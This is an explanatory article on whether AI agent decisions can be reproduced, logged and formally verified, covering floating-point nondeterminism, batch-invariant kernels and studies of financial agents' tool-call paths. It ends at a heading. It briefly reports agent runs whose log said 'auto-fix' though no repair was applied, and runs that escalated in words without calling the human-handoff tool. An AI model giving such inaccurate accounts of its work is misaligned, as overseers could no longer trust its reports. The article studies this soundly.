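# Reproducibility, audit trails and formal proofs for AI decisions, compared with incident data

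## What would it mean to reproduce, audit or verify an AI decision?

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence in decisions about credit, medical care, employment and public services. Engineers have three main ways to make such decisions checkable, all older than the current technology. They can run the system again to see whether it gives the same result. They can keep an audit trail, a chronological record of inputs, outputs, actions and configuration that lets others reconstruct what happened. And they can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Being able to repeat, trace and prove things about a decision does not by itself make the decision safe, though people who sell or regulate AI systems often speak as if it did.

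A bank might use an AI agent, a program built around a language model, to sort alerts about payments that its monitoring software flags as unusual. For each alert, the agent looks up some records and returns one of three words: dismiss, investigate or escalate. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, set up a synthetic version of this task with three tools: a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score. Now suppose that an alert concerns a €40,000 payment to a trading company owned by a man under sanctions, whose name is spelled differently on the sanctions list. The sanctions check returns no match, the customer's profile looks ordinary and the risk score is low. The agent returns "dismiss", and the bank sends the money.

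### Why anyone would want the guarantees

It is reasonable to want records and reruns of AI decisions, because a customer can hardly contest a decision that the company cannot reconstruct. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later judge unsuitable. To answer a complaint that arrives months later, the bank has to know which version of the model was live on the day of the conversation, which instructions and settings it ran with, and who approved them. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

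Liability raises the same difficulty with more parties. One firm trains the model, another may adapt it, and the bank deploys it, so without a common record each can blame the others. Regulators want records for their own inspections, and the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. Engineers have the most obvious need, because a fault that nobody can reproduce is very hard to repair. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against exact repetition as a general goal, but they still accept that it is useful for debugging, some scientific audits, and regression tests (checks that a software change has not broken something that used to work).

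Reruns can also test whether a particular detail affected an agent's decision, which is hard to test reliably with a human clerk. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that an agent is a program that a researcher can reset and run again on altered data. They use this to estimate how far an agent's choice of statistical analysis depended on the results it had already seen. A bank could similarly change only the customer's nationality in the alert, run the agent many times on both versions, and compare how often it dismisses each.

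### Four claims about one alert

When somebody describes the bank's agent as reproducible, auditable and verified, and therefore safe, the description contains four separate claims.

1. The record is authentic and complete: nobody has altered the log of this alert, and the log contains everything that ran.
2. A rerun gives the same result: the same alert produces the same word again.
3. Someone has proved a stated property, for instance that the agent never returns dismiss when the sanctions tool has reported a match.
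4. Fewer harmful outcomes follow: fewer sanctioned payments get through than would have got through otherwise.

The sanctioned man received the €40,000, which is consistent with a perfect log and with a thousand reruns that all end in "dismiss". It is also consistent with the proof, because the sanctions tool never reported a match.

Harm can also fall without help from logs, reruns or proofs. If the bank had a competent person review every dismissal, it might catch the odd spelling even with poor logs, an agent whose answers changed from day to day, and no proofs. The four claims therefore need separate evidence.

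### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, on average about four characters of English according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers. At each step the model takes the text so far and assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

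probability of token i = exp(uᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for".

| Next token | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
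|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it nearly evenly across all tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

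The agent's verdicts work the same way as the toy words. If "dismiss" has a probability of 0.59 and "investigate" 0.32, the bank will dismiss this alert in about six runs out of ten and investigate it in about three, even if the alert and the model stay the same.

There are two standard ways to remove chance. One is to fix the random seed, the number that a computer's formula normally starts from when it produces "random" draws. The same seed gives the same series of draws. The other is greedy choice, which means always taking the token with the highest probability. Sampling approaches greedy choice as the temperature goes to zero. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy choice always generates exactly the same string when the model and context are identical. This is true mathematically, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models vary in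 practice even at temperature zero.

Greedy choice does not make the answer better. If a model would have dismissed the alert six times in ten, greedy choice makes it dismiss the alert every time. Nobody sees the runs in which the model would have sent the case to an investigator, which might have made somebody look again. This is a large part of Joshi and colleagues' objection that a single fixed answer per prompt hides the distribution of the model's other possible answers, including the rare and dangerous ones.

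### What an agent adds

So far the model has only been choosing words, but it can also act as part of an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop with its environment, in which it observes, keeps some state, chooses an action, acts, and adjusts to the result. In the bank, the model's first output may be a request for a sanctions check. The surrounding software runs the check and adds the result to the text the model continues from. One different token early on can therefore change the lookup and the evidence for every later step.

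The environment can also change by itself. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists live databases, web pages, files, clock time and the agent's own stored memory among the things that make runs differ. Gunsilius and colleagues express the whole process as Q = 𝒜ᵣ(D, Ξ). In the bank's case, r is the standing instructions, D is the alert, Q is the verdict, and Ξ is all the randomness in the model's responses and in what the tools return. Fixing the model's seed controls only part of Ξ.

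Suppose the maintainers of the sanctions list add the second spelling on Wednesday, and on Thursday the bank reruns the old alert and gets "escalate". It would be odd to call this a failure of reproducibility, since the agent had different facts in front of it. Khatchadourian accordingly uses "replay" to mean repeating an execution under stated conditions and then comparing it with the retained record. Khatchadourian also distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled one, in which the experimenter supplies frozen responses. If the agent in a controlled rerun requests something it did not request before, the record contains no response, and the experimenter needs a rule for that case.

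Some replays do not run the model at all. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents that has one mode for reading the old record and another that reruns the agent's program with the stored model responses and tool results. The second mode would reproduce the bank's dismissal very reliably, because the recorder already holds it. A buyer who hears that an agent's decisions are "replayable" should ask which kind of replay the seller means.

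An AI agent's run can be recorded in detail and still not be exactly reproducible. *Inquest* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the source of software faults. Its developers store every prompt, response and decision, and its tools return identical results on replay, but two runs with the same seed can still produce different text.

Bitwise reproducibility means that a rerun on the same input gives the same output, bit for bit. Statistical reproducibility is weaker and requires only that the pattern of results over many runs stay the same. For example, an alert that was dismissed in about sixty of every hundred runs in March should be dismissed at about the same rate in June. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility and think it is the better target for most purposes. It may well be for the bank's risk department, but the customer's result comes from a single run,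 and a stable sixty per cent rate does little to explain that result to her.

It also matters who reruns the decision. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the ACM, the main computing society, defines repeatability as researchers being able to repeat their own computation, and reproducibility as an independent group getting the same result from the original materials. A bank that reruns its own agent in its own data centre has shown only repeatability.

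A few matching reruns also do not prove that an agent is consistent. Khatchadourian considers an agent that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43% of the time. A bank that stops after three runs therefore has a good chance of wrongly concluding that its agent always gives the same answer.

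### What a record holds and what a proof covers

An authentic record may still be incomplete. A record is tamper-evident if later changes to it can be detected, even if they can't be prevented. Capture completeness means that the record contains everything that actually ran. If the sanctions tool timed out, the agent tried again, and the logging software kept only the second attempt, the log is incomplete from the start, and protection against tampering will not reveal the gap. A complete log can also be hard to review. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that a reviewer with a full list of an agent's steps must still work out which of them bear on a particular conclusion.

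A proof covers more than one run. It starts from a specification, the precise statement of the property to be proved, such as "for every alert on which the sanctions tool reports a match, the output is not dismiss". If the proof is correct, the property holds for every case in the stated set. The bank might instead test ten thousand alerts and find no violation, which is good evidence about those ten thousand. *Vosti* (2026), a work on repeatable model output, states that passing its own tests likewise does not establish a property beyond the tested cases.

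There is a simple way to prove that the bank's rule holds. Engineers can put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment system. Whenever the sanctions tool has reported a match, this code changes "dismiss" to "escalate". The engineers then only need to prove that those few lines work correctly for any model output. The proof assumes that every dismissal passes through the code and that the tool's result reaches it unaltered.

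Without such a safeguard, exact repetition does not protect against error. An agent that dismisses a matched alert under fixed conditions will dismiss it every time those conditions are repeated, and Khatchadourian remarks that an agent that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect agreement.

Repeatability can itself be proved. *BlockLock* (2026) states that a model's raw scores will be bitwise identical at every step, whatever other requests the server is processing, provided that the deployment stays fixed and three listed conditions hold. The proof uses induction over tokens to show that the scores agree at the first step and that, if they agree at one step, they agree at the next. The theorem no longer applies if the bank changes its deployment, and while it does apply, it guarantees that bad dismissals will be repeated as well as good ones.

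In practice, programs called verifiers do much of the proving. A verifier is sound if everything it declares proven is true of the object it analyses. The guarantee covers only that object, which may be the source code from March while the bank's servers run the version from June. Even if the versions match, soundness does not ensure that the specification is the right one. The bank's rule refers to a match reported by the tool, but the bank cares about whether the payee is in fact under sanctions. Some vendors now advertise answers from language models as provably correct, and the meaning of that claim also depends on what exactly was proven.

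### Counting harm

An incident is an event in which a system's operation caused harm, or an unauthorised act that could have caused it. The sanctioned payment is an incident, and so is an agent closing a customer's account without permission, even if a colleague reopens it within the hour. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as runs, hours or miles. If the agent handles 40,000 alerts in a year and the bank finds that it wrongly dismissed 12 of them, the rate is 0.3 per thousand alerts.

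To support the claim that harm has fallen, the bank needs that figure for two comparable situations, with and without the new measures. The numerator is hard to count. A customer whose payment the bank has wrongly blocked will complain, but the sanctioned man will not, so the bank may learn of that mistake only when an investigator calls or someone rechecks a sample of dismissed alerts. Better records make such checks easier, so known incidents might well rise in the year after the bank introduces them, even if the true number stays the same or drops. Conversely, if staff hear that the agent is "verified" and stop rechecking its dismissals, known incidents will fall, and the bank will be unable to tell whether harm has fallen too.

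## Why can the same model answer the same input differently, and can that be stopped?

The bank's agent may return different verdicts on the same alert even with the temperature at zero. At that setting, a language model always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can differ slightly from one run to the next, partly because of how computers round numbers and partly because of how servers share chips among many customers.

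### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers that are not whole in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the size. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which it stores as 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 makes 1008, which it stores as 1010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. This also complicates proofs about neural networks.

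Real computers keep more digits than this, though not always many more. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, holds only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as exactly 1. Longer formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, all close to the true total of zero.

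### How other people's requests change the order

A model computes each token's score with an enormous number of additions, usually on a GPU, a chip with many cores that work at the same time. Serving one request at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so servers combine requests into a batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice, dynamic batching, in which the same request may be batched with different other requests on each run.

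The size of the batch affects the arithmetic. When the server is busy, a kernel (a program that carries out one operation on a GPU) can give each core whole sums to calculate. When the server is quiet, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split one long sum across several cores and add up the partial results at the end. This is faster, but it changes the grouping, just as adding the two 4s first did. The bank's alert may therefore get slightly different scores at three in the morning than at noon, although no other customer's data enters the calculation.

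Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels a language model normally uses to produce text do not add results in whatever order the chip's cores finish. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Many people nevertheless attribute the varying answers to cores finishing in an unpredictable order, and Yuan and colleagues write that "thread scheduling" determines the order. The lab accepts that some kernels do work this way. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it will produce exactly the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests, so the server looks random to the customer. Switching from GPUs to ordinary processors would not help, since the batch size would still vary.

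Engineers might have to give up some parallel work if concurrent threads were the cause, but if the batch is the cause, they need kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the load. Such kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct. The responses diverged further after that, producing the 80 versions.

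### From one token to a different text

A rounding difference changes the output only if two tokens have nearly the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

Such flips are rare. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the output of five models at various batch sizes with a fixed reference output, using two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. The comparison counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of these tokens flipped. For four of the five models, the alternative token was always among the three highest-scoring.

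Once a token has flipped, it becomes part of the input for every later token. Gond and colleagues first ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them under traffic. In most cases, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and hardly any tokens matched in sequence after it. Chu and colleagues found that the numerical error in the models' stored state stayed level until the flip and then jumped, by a factor of about 40 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, because from that point the two runs were storing different text.

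A low rate per token can therefore mean a high rate per answer. Suppose each token has an independent 0.5% chance of flipping. A one-token answer would change in one run out of 200, a 200-token answer in nearly two runs out of three, and a 1,000-token answer in almost every run. This is a rough model, since flips concentrate where the scores are close. Still, it suggests that the bank's agent will repeat itself quite reliably if it writes only "dismiss", but much less reliably if it first reasons at length or chooses which tools to call.

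A model often reaches the same answer even when its text changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test at three levels of server load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Overall accuracy barely moved, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen, so the average alone would not have shown that the load had changed 33 answers. A bank could likewise report a steady error rate while the verdict on a particular alert depended on how busy the server was.

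### Changing the machine as well

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware too. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning, was the least stable. When it ran in BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", which a reader could easily mistake for the range from lowest to highest score. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a few changed answers can change the score a lot. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

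Answer length varied even more. On AIME'24, the length had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens for an average problem, with a cap of 32,768. The two tested models that do not reason at length varied by about 120 and 210 tokens. During long reasoning, a flip has more chances to occur and can change more of the text that follows.

Raising the precision from BF16 to FP32, a 32-bit format, cut the share of MATH500 problems on which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced diverging texts from more than 90% to 2.2%. But FP32 also doubled memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before use. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of problems produced diverging texts with it.

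Extra precision makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size. Reducing the rounding noise tenfold therefore makes flips about ten times rarer, but they don't stop until the noise is zero. To eliminate them, engineers have to keep the additions in a fixed order.

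### Three operations that need a fixed order

In a language model, three kinds of operation add up long lists of numbers, and Thinking Machines Lab rewrote all three.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant version adds the squares in the same order for every batch size, for instance by always computing a token's whole sum on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when there are few requests, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

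Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies a token's numbers by the model's weights and adds the products. Standard software picks a kernel to suit the size of the matrices, and some of those kernels split the sums. The GPU's special instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers may also add in different internal orders. The remedy is to use one kernel configuration for every size. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel does this and was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library in the lab's own test. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernel on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B and found a 63% loss at peak speed.

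Attention is the hardest of the three. It combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text. The server may process a long prompt all at once or in several pieces, and it may reuse stored results if it has already processed the same beginning. The lab's version arranges the stored data the same way in all these cases. It also cuts long sums into parts of a fixed size, whereas ordinary software chooses the number of parts based on how many cores need work. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might always use three parts of 256 and one of 232, even if four parts of 250 would share the work more evenly.

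With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

### What the engines offer in late 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes built on this idea. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, an operator can turn the mode on with a single setting. The feature is still in beta and runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have checked it on a list of models that includes versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open models. It switches off several optimisations. When an operator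 splits a model across several GPUs, the mode does not yet support certain unusual layer sizes, though none of the listed models has them.

Model developers also want exact repetition, because rounding differences can spoil reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, one program generates a model's answers and another recomputes their probabilities to train on them, and the two can round differently. In one run by Xin and colleagues with standard software, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while a run with bit-identical calculations reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse, though a statistical correction was also enough to prevent it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes batch-invariant kernels that the company built to get bit-identical results in training and in use.

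Deterministic answers can still slow an ordinary service substantially. Gond and colleagues found that 11 simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens a second in SGLang's normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Several research groups have looked for faster methods.

| Method | How it obtains the same output | Time compared with normal mode | Measured by |
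|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | One fixed kernel for each operation | 1.59 to 6.34 times | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | One fixed kernel for each operation | 2.83 to 10.3 times | Xin and colleagues |
| Detent | Fast kernels, chosen without regard to the batch | 1.04 to 1.17 times | Xin and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Normal kernels, then a check of every token | 1.48 to 1.72 times | Chu and colleagues |
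| MarginGate | Normal kernels, then a check where scores are close | 1.09 to 1.85 times | Chu and colleagues |

The two groups used different hardware and workloads, so the top three rows can't be compared directly with the bottom two. The worst figures for the built-in modes are partly due to overloaded servers, whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues gave each system only as much traffic as it could handle, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent on the two workloads they report.

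According to Detent, many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels as the load changes. Detent identifies the few values that influence this switching and holds them constant. Those values have to suit the traffic. With settings tuned for short chats, one model took more than four times as long on long documents as it did with the right settings.

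LLM-42 lets the server work normally, then recalculates groups of recent tokens in a fixed order and rolls back if any differ. The bank could use it only for payment decisions. MarginGate reduces the extra work further by checking only tokens whose closest alternative scored nearly as high. On Llama-3.1-8B it checked 19% of the tokens and added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking all of them. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it had to check half the tokens and was slower than LLM-42, though Chu and colleagues note that their prototype repairs errors inefficiently. They also set the threshold by testing, so MarginGate could still miss a flip between tokens whose scores are further apart. *BlockLock* keeps the standard kernels and fixes the size and shape of the batch in which a protected request runs, so that other requests cannot change the order of its additions.

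### What can still break a rerun

All of these methods assume that the rest of the system stays the same. Xin and colleagues promise identical output only within one deployment, with the same engine version, type and number of GPUs, and settings. A software update may bring in a new kernel that adds numbers in a different order. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, a work on AI agents that write GPU kernels, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) confirmed 19 violations of batch invariance among 83 released pieces of code to which the property applied. Even within one engine version, Xin and colleagues found that answers sampled with a fixed seed in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

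New hardware is a bigger obstacle, because each generation of Nvidia chips has its own undocumented way of rounding inside its matrix units. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three generations of GPU at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems gave different text on at least one pair of chips. They then rewrote the matrix multiplications to use only arithmetic that an international standard specifies exactly, in an order that depends only on the matrix sizes. This removed almost all the differences. One problem, in one of 12 combinations of model and test, still produced a different token. They traced this to the attention kernel, which they had not rewritten. For now, an auditor whose chips differ from the bank's would usually need a statistical check that tolerates small numerical differences.

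Sometimes the input has changed without anyone noticing. The standard template for Llama-3.2 puts the current date into the model's instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that when a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different results on different GPUs for this reason alone. A bank that stores the customer's alert but not the complete text sent to the model could also mistake a changed input for inconsistent model behavior.

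Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When experts' scores are close, rounding can change which ones are chosen, just as it can change which word is chosen. The engine may also choose the experts' kernels according to the batch. Batch-invariant kernels can handle both problems, and Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model. But Xin and colleagues have to assume that, mathematically, a request's result depends only on that request. Some mixture-of-experts designs break this assumption by limiting how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, so other customers' tokens can displace one's own. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this. Some 8-bit number formats also break the assumption, because the software chooses one scale for the whole batch.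 *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no evaluation of a comparable remedy for text-to-image models.

For many companies, though, the main obstacle is that they don't run the model themselves. A bank that pays for access to a hosted model cannot choose the GPU, the batch size or the kernels, and it may not be able to set the temperature or the seed. The provider can change the software or the model while keeping the same name. Once the provider retires the model, the bank cannot rerun it, which matters because a customer may complain about a decision years after it was made. If the bank kept careful records, it can still show what the model returned.

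*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", which is fair for an organisation that holds the model's weights. It can keep the same model, engine, hardware and settings for as long as it expects complaints, and accept slower answers or spend more on chips. Whether it should depends on what it wants the reruns for.

Making a model's output repeatable does not make it more accurate. In the GSM8K test by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode produced exactly the same text for every problem at all three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, its accuracy was 93.6%, about the same as in the normal mode. It got the same problems wrong each time, about 84 of the 1,319.

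## When an agent repeats its decision, has it repeated the steps behind it?

An organisation that runs its own model can make it produce exactly the same text each time, though it runs more slowly. A bank that pays for a hosted model usually can't. Its agent also calls tools, so a rerun may differ in what the agent looks up as well as in what it writes. Suppose the bank reruns the alert about the €40,000 payment and gets "dismiss" again. The two decisions could still rest on different evidence, because the agent may have searched the sanctions list for the trading company's owner in the first run and only for the company itself in the second.

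Agents often seem to repeat a decision without repeating the steps behind it. On *DFAH-Bench*, a set of tests for financial agents, two hosted models repeated their decisions about 95% of the time but repeated their full sequence of steps only about half the time (Khatchadourian, 2026).

### Five levels of comparison

In an earlier study, Khatchadourian distinguished five things that a reviewer can compare between two runs.

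| Level | A difference it can reveal in the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Decision | One run ends in "dismiss", the other in "escalate" |
| Set of tools | Only one run used the sanctions check |
| Order of tools | One run checked the risk score first, or checked the sanctions list twice |
| Arguments | Both runs checked the list, but for different names |
| Results | Both runs checked the same name, but the list had changed in between |

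From the second row down, two runs that match at a finer level also match at the coarser ones. For example, two runs that used the same tools in the same order must have used the same set of tools. This guarantee doesn't extend to the decision, because an agent can make identical tool calls and still reach a different decision.

*DFAH-Bench* scores each case by the share of runs that match the most common result:

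decision agreement = maxᵧ #{r : dᵣ = y} ÷ N

path agreement = maxₜ #{r : tᵣ = t} ÷ N

Here N is the number of runs of the case, dᵣ and tᵣ are the decision and the path (the recorded sequence of tool calls) in run r, and # counts the runs that satisfy the condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, ran one case three times. The case comes from a task in which the agent handles faulty financial data.

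| Run | Tools called, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | historical fixes, reference data, human escalation | escalate |
| 2 | reference data, historical fixes | escalate |
| 3 | historical fixes, reference data | escalate |

Decision agreement is 1 because all three decisions match, but path agreement is 1/3 because all three paths differ. If the reviewer ignores the order of the steps, runs 2 and 3 match and path agreement rises to 2/3. The agent answered "escalate" every time, but run 1 was the only run in which it called the tool that hands the case to a person. This may not matter if the company's software acts on the word, but if the software relies on the tool call, nobody would have looked at the case in runs 2 and 3.

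The number of runs also matters, because an inconsistent agent can still give matching results over a few runs. An agent that gives a different label one time in ten will give the same label in all k runs with probability 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, so the bank would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

### What repeated and what didn't

The earlier study covers 2,957 runs on two synthetic tasks of 50 cases each. In one, the agent triages alerts about transactions, as the bank's agent does. In the other, it decides whether to repair a faulty data record, quarantine it or escalate it. Khatchadourian counted the share of cases on which every run agreed, which is stricter than the formulas above. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, used the same set of tools on 56%, and used tools in the same order on 26%. *DFAH-Bench*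 scores the same configuration higher, at 94.7% for decisions and 67.3% for paths, because its formula gives two thirds of a point when two of the three runs match.

An agent can also repeat its steps but change its decision. On the alerts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool sequence in 92% of cases but its decision in only 86%. A reviewer who compared only the tool sequences would have missed some of the changed decisions.

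Perfect agreement can also be trivial. Granite 3.3, a small IBM model that served as a text-only baseline, called no tools in 400 runs and therefore scored 100% on path agreement. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 cases. An agent that gives almost every case the same label will tend to repeat itself. The software may also have contributed, because it recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer and did not mark these substitutions.

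The later experiment fixed this fault and recorded more detail. On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases. Ten of the 600 runs had an unusable record. Khatchadourian excluded every case with such a run, which left 570 runs. One of the four combinations of model and task then had 44 usable cases, one fewer than the plan required.

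| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, when all three differ, so the bottom row is closer to the minimum than it looks. Even when every run reached the same decision, the full path varied in about two thirds of cases. The requests used the providers' default sampling settings, so random token selection, as well as rounding, could have contributed to the variation.

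Agents don't always behave like this. Two local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, each ran 50 cases of a different task eight times. They had to reconcile two financial records, and every case required the same four lookups. Qwen's eight runs of one case had formatting errors. In all the other cases, the decision, the final text and the required calls with their arguments and results repeated exactly. A company that wants repeatable steps may therefore do better to limit the agent's choices than to look for a steadier model. But this experiment changed the models, the machines and the task at once, so it can't show which made the difference.

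All of this evidence comes from one author, Khatchadourian of IBM, who also wrote the cases. No independent expert has judged whether the decisions were financially correct. The two papers share some of their older records, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The July runs are new, but they use the same kinds of task. Khatchadourian has removed a third task, with 2,612 runs, because its totals and labels were inconsistent. He has also dropped a pooled correlation that appeared in earlier presentations of the first study. The September 2026 paper on the recorder *NovaFabric* still cites that study for the finding that an agent's consistency and accuracy are not detectably correlated, which is apparently the withdrawn result.

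### Whether a different path matters

Some differences are harmless, such as the order of two independent lookups. In the older records, *DFAH-Bench* found 627 cases with unanimous decisions, and the path varied in 122 of them. Only the order changed in 17, and in 58 the agent used the same tools a different number of times. In the remaining 47 the set of tools changed, and in 36 of those the change involved a control or an action, not just a source of evidence. Khatchadourian can't say how many of these calls the cases required.

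Arguments are harder to judge because they often contain free text. In one July case, about a missing security identifier, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated. The runs count as three different paths because it worded its reason to the human reviewer differently each time. But it also used two different phrases to search the history of earlier repairs. One returned nothing, and the other returned an entry about 50 earlier cases that had all gone to a person. The bank's agent could miss a sanctioned customer in the same way if it searched for different spellings in different runs.

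Differences in wording probably explain only part of the variation. When Khatchadourian compared only what the tools returned, ignoring tool names and arguments, agreement rose to 54.3% for Terra and 56.9% for Sonnet 5.

Averages can hide cases that a reviewer needs to see. In the older records, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.625% on both decisions and paths, but the scores matched only because two cases cancelled each other out. In one, all eight runs made the same calls, but one returned a different decision. In the other, all eight returned "auto-fix", but one stopped after testing the repair and never applied it. A log that kept only the decision would show eight repaired records when there were only seven.

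### When the same call is missing from every record

Comparing paths only works if the record contains them. Khatchadourian tested this in September 2026 by deleting calls from complete records. Two small local models each ran eight arithmetic cases three times, for 48 runs in total. Half the cases required three tool calls, and the other half gave the model all the numbers in advance. Before the deletions, every run of a case had produced the same decision and path.

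Khatchadourian then made two damaged copies of each record, one without the first call and one without any calls. Agreement stayed perfect in both sets because every run of a case had lost the same calls. All the damaged records also passed a format check, because an empty list is a valid list.

A check for required tools did better, flagging the 24 runs whose cases needed the tools but missing the 24 whose calls were optional. The dispatcher, the part of the software that carries out tool calls, had separately recorded each call as it finished. Comparing the agent's log with the dispatcher's record exposed all 48 omissions in each set of damaged copies and flagged none of the intact records.

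The test doesn't show how often logs lose calls in practice, because Khatchadourian made the deletions deliberately. The dispatcher and the logging software also ran in the same process, so a single fault could affect both records. A bank would get a stronger check by comparing its agent's log with one kept by the sanctions database. Audit trails address the separate problem of protecting a record once it exists, using hash chains and signatures.

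### Consistent decisions that break the rule

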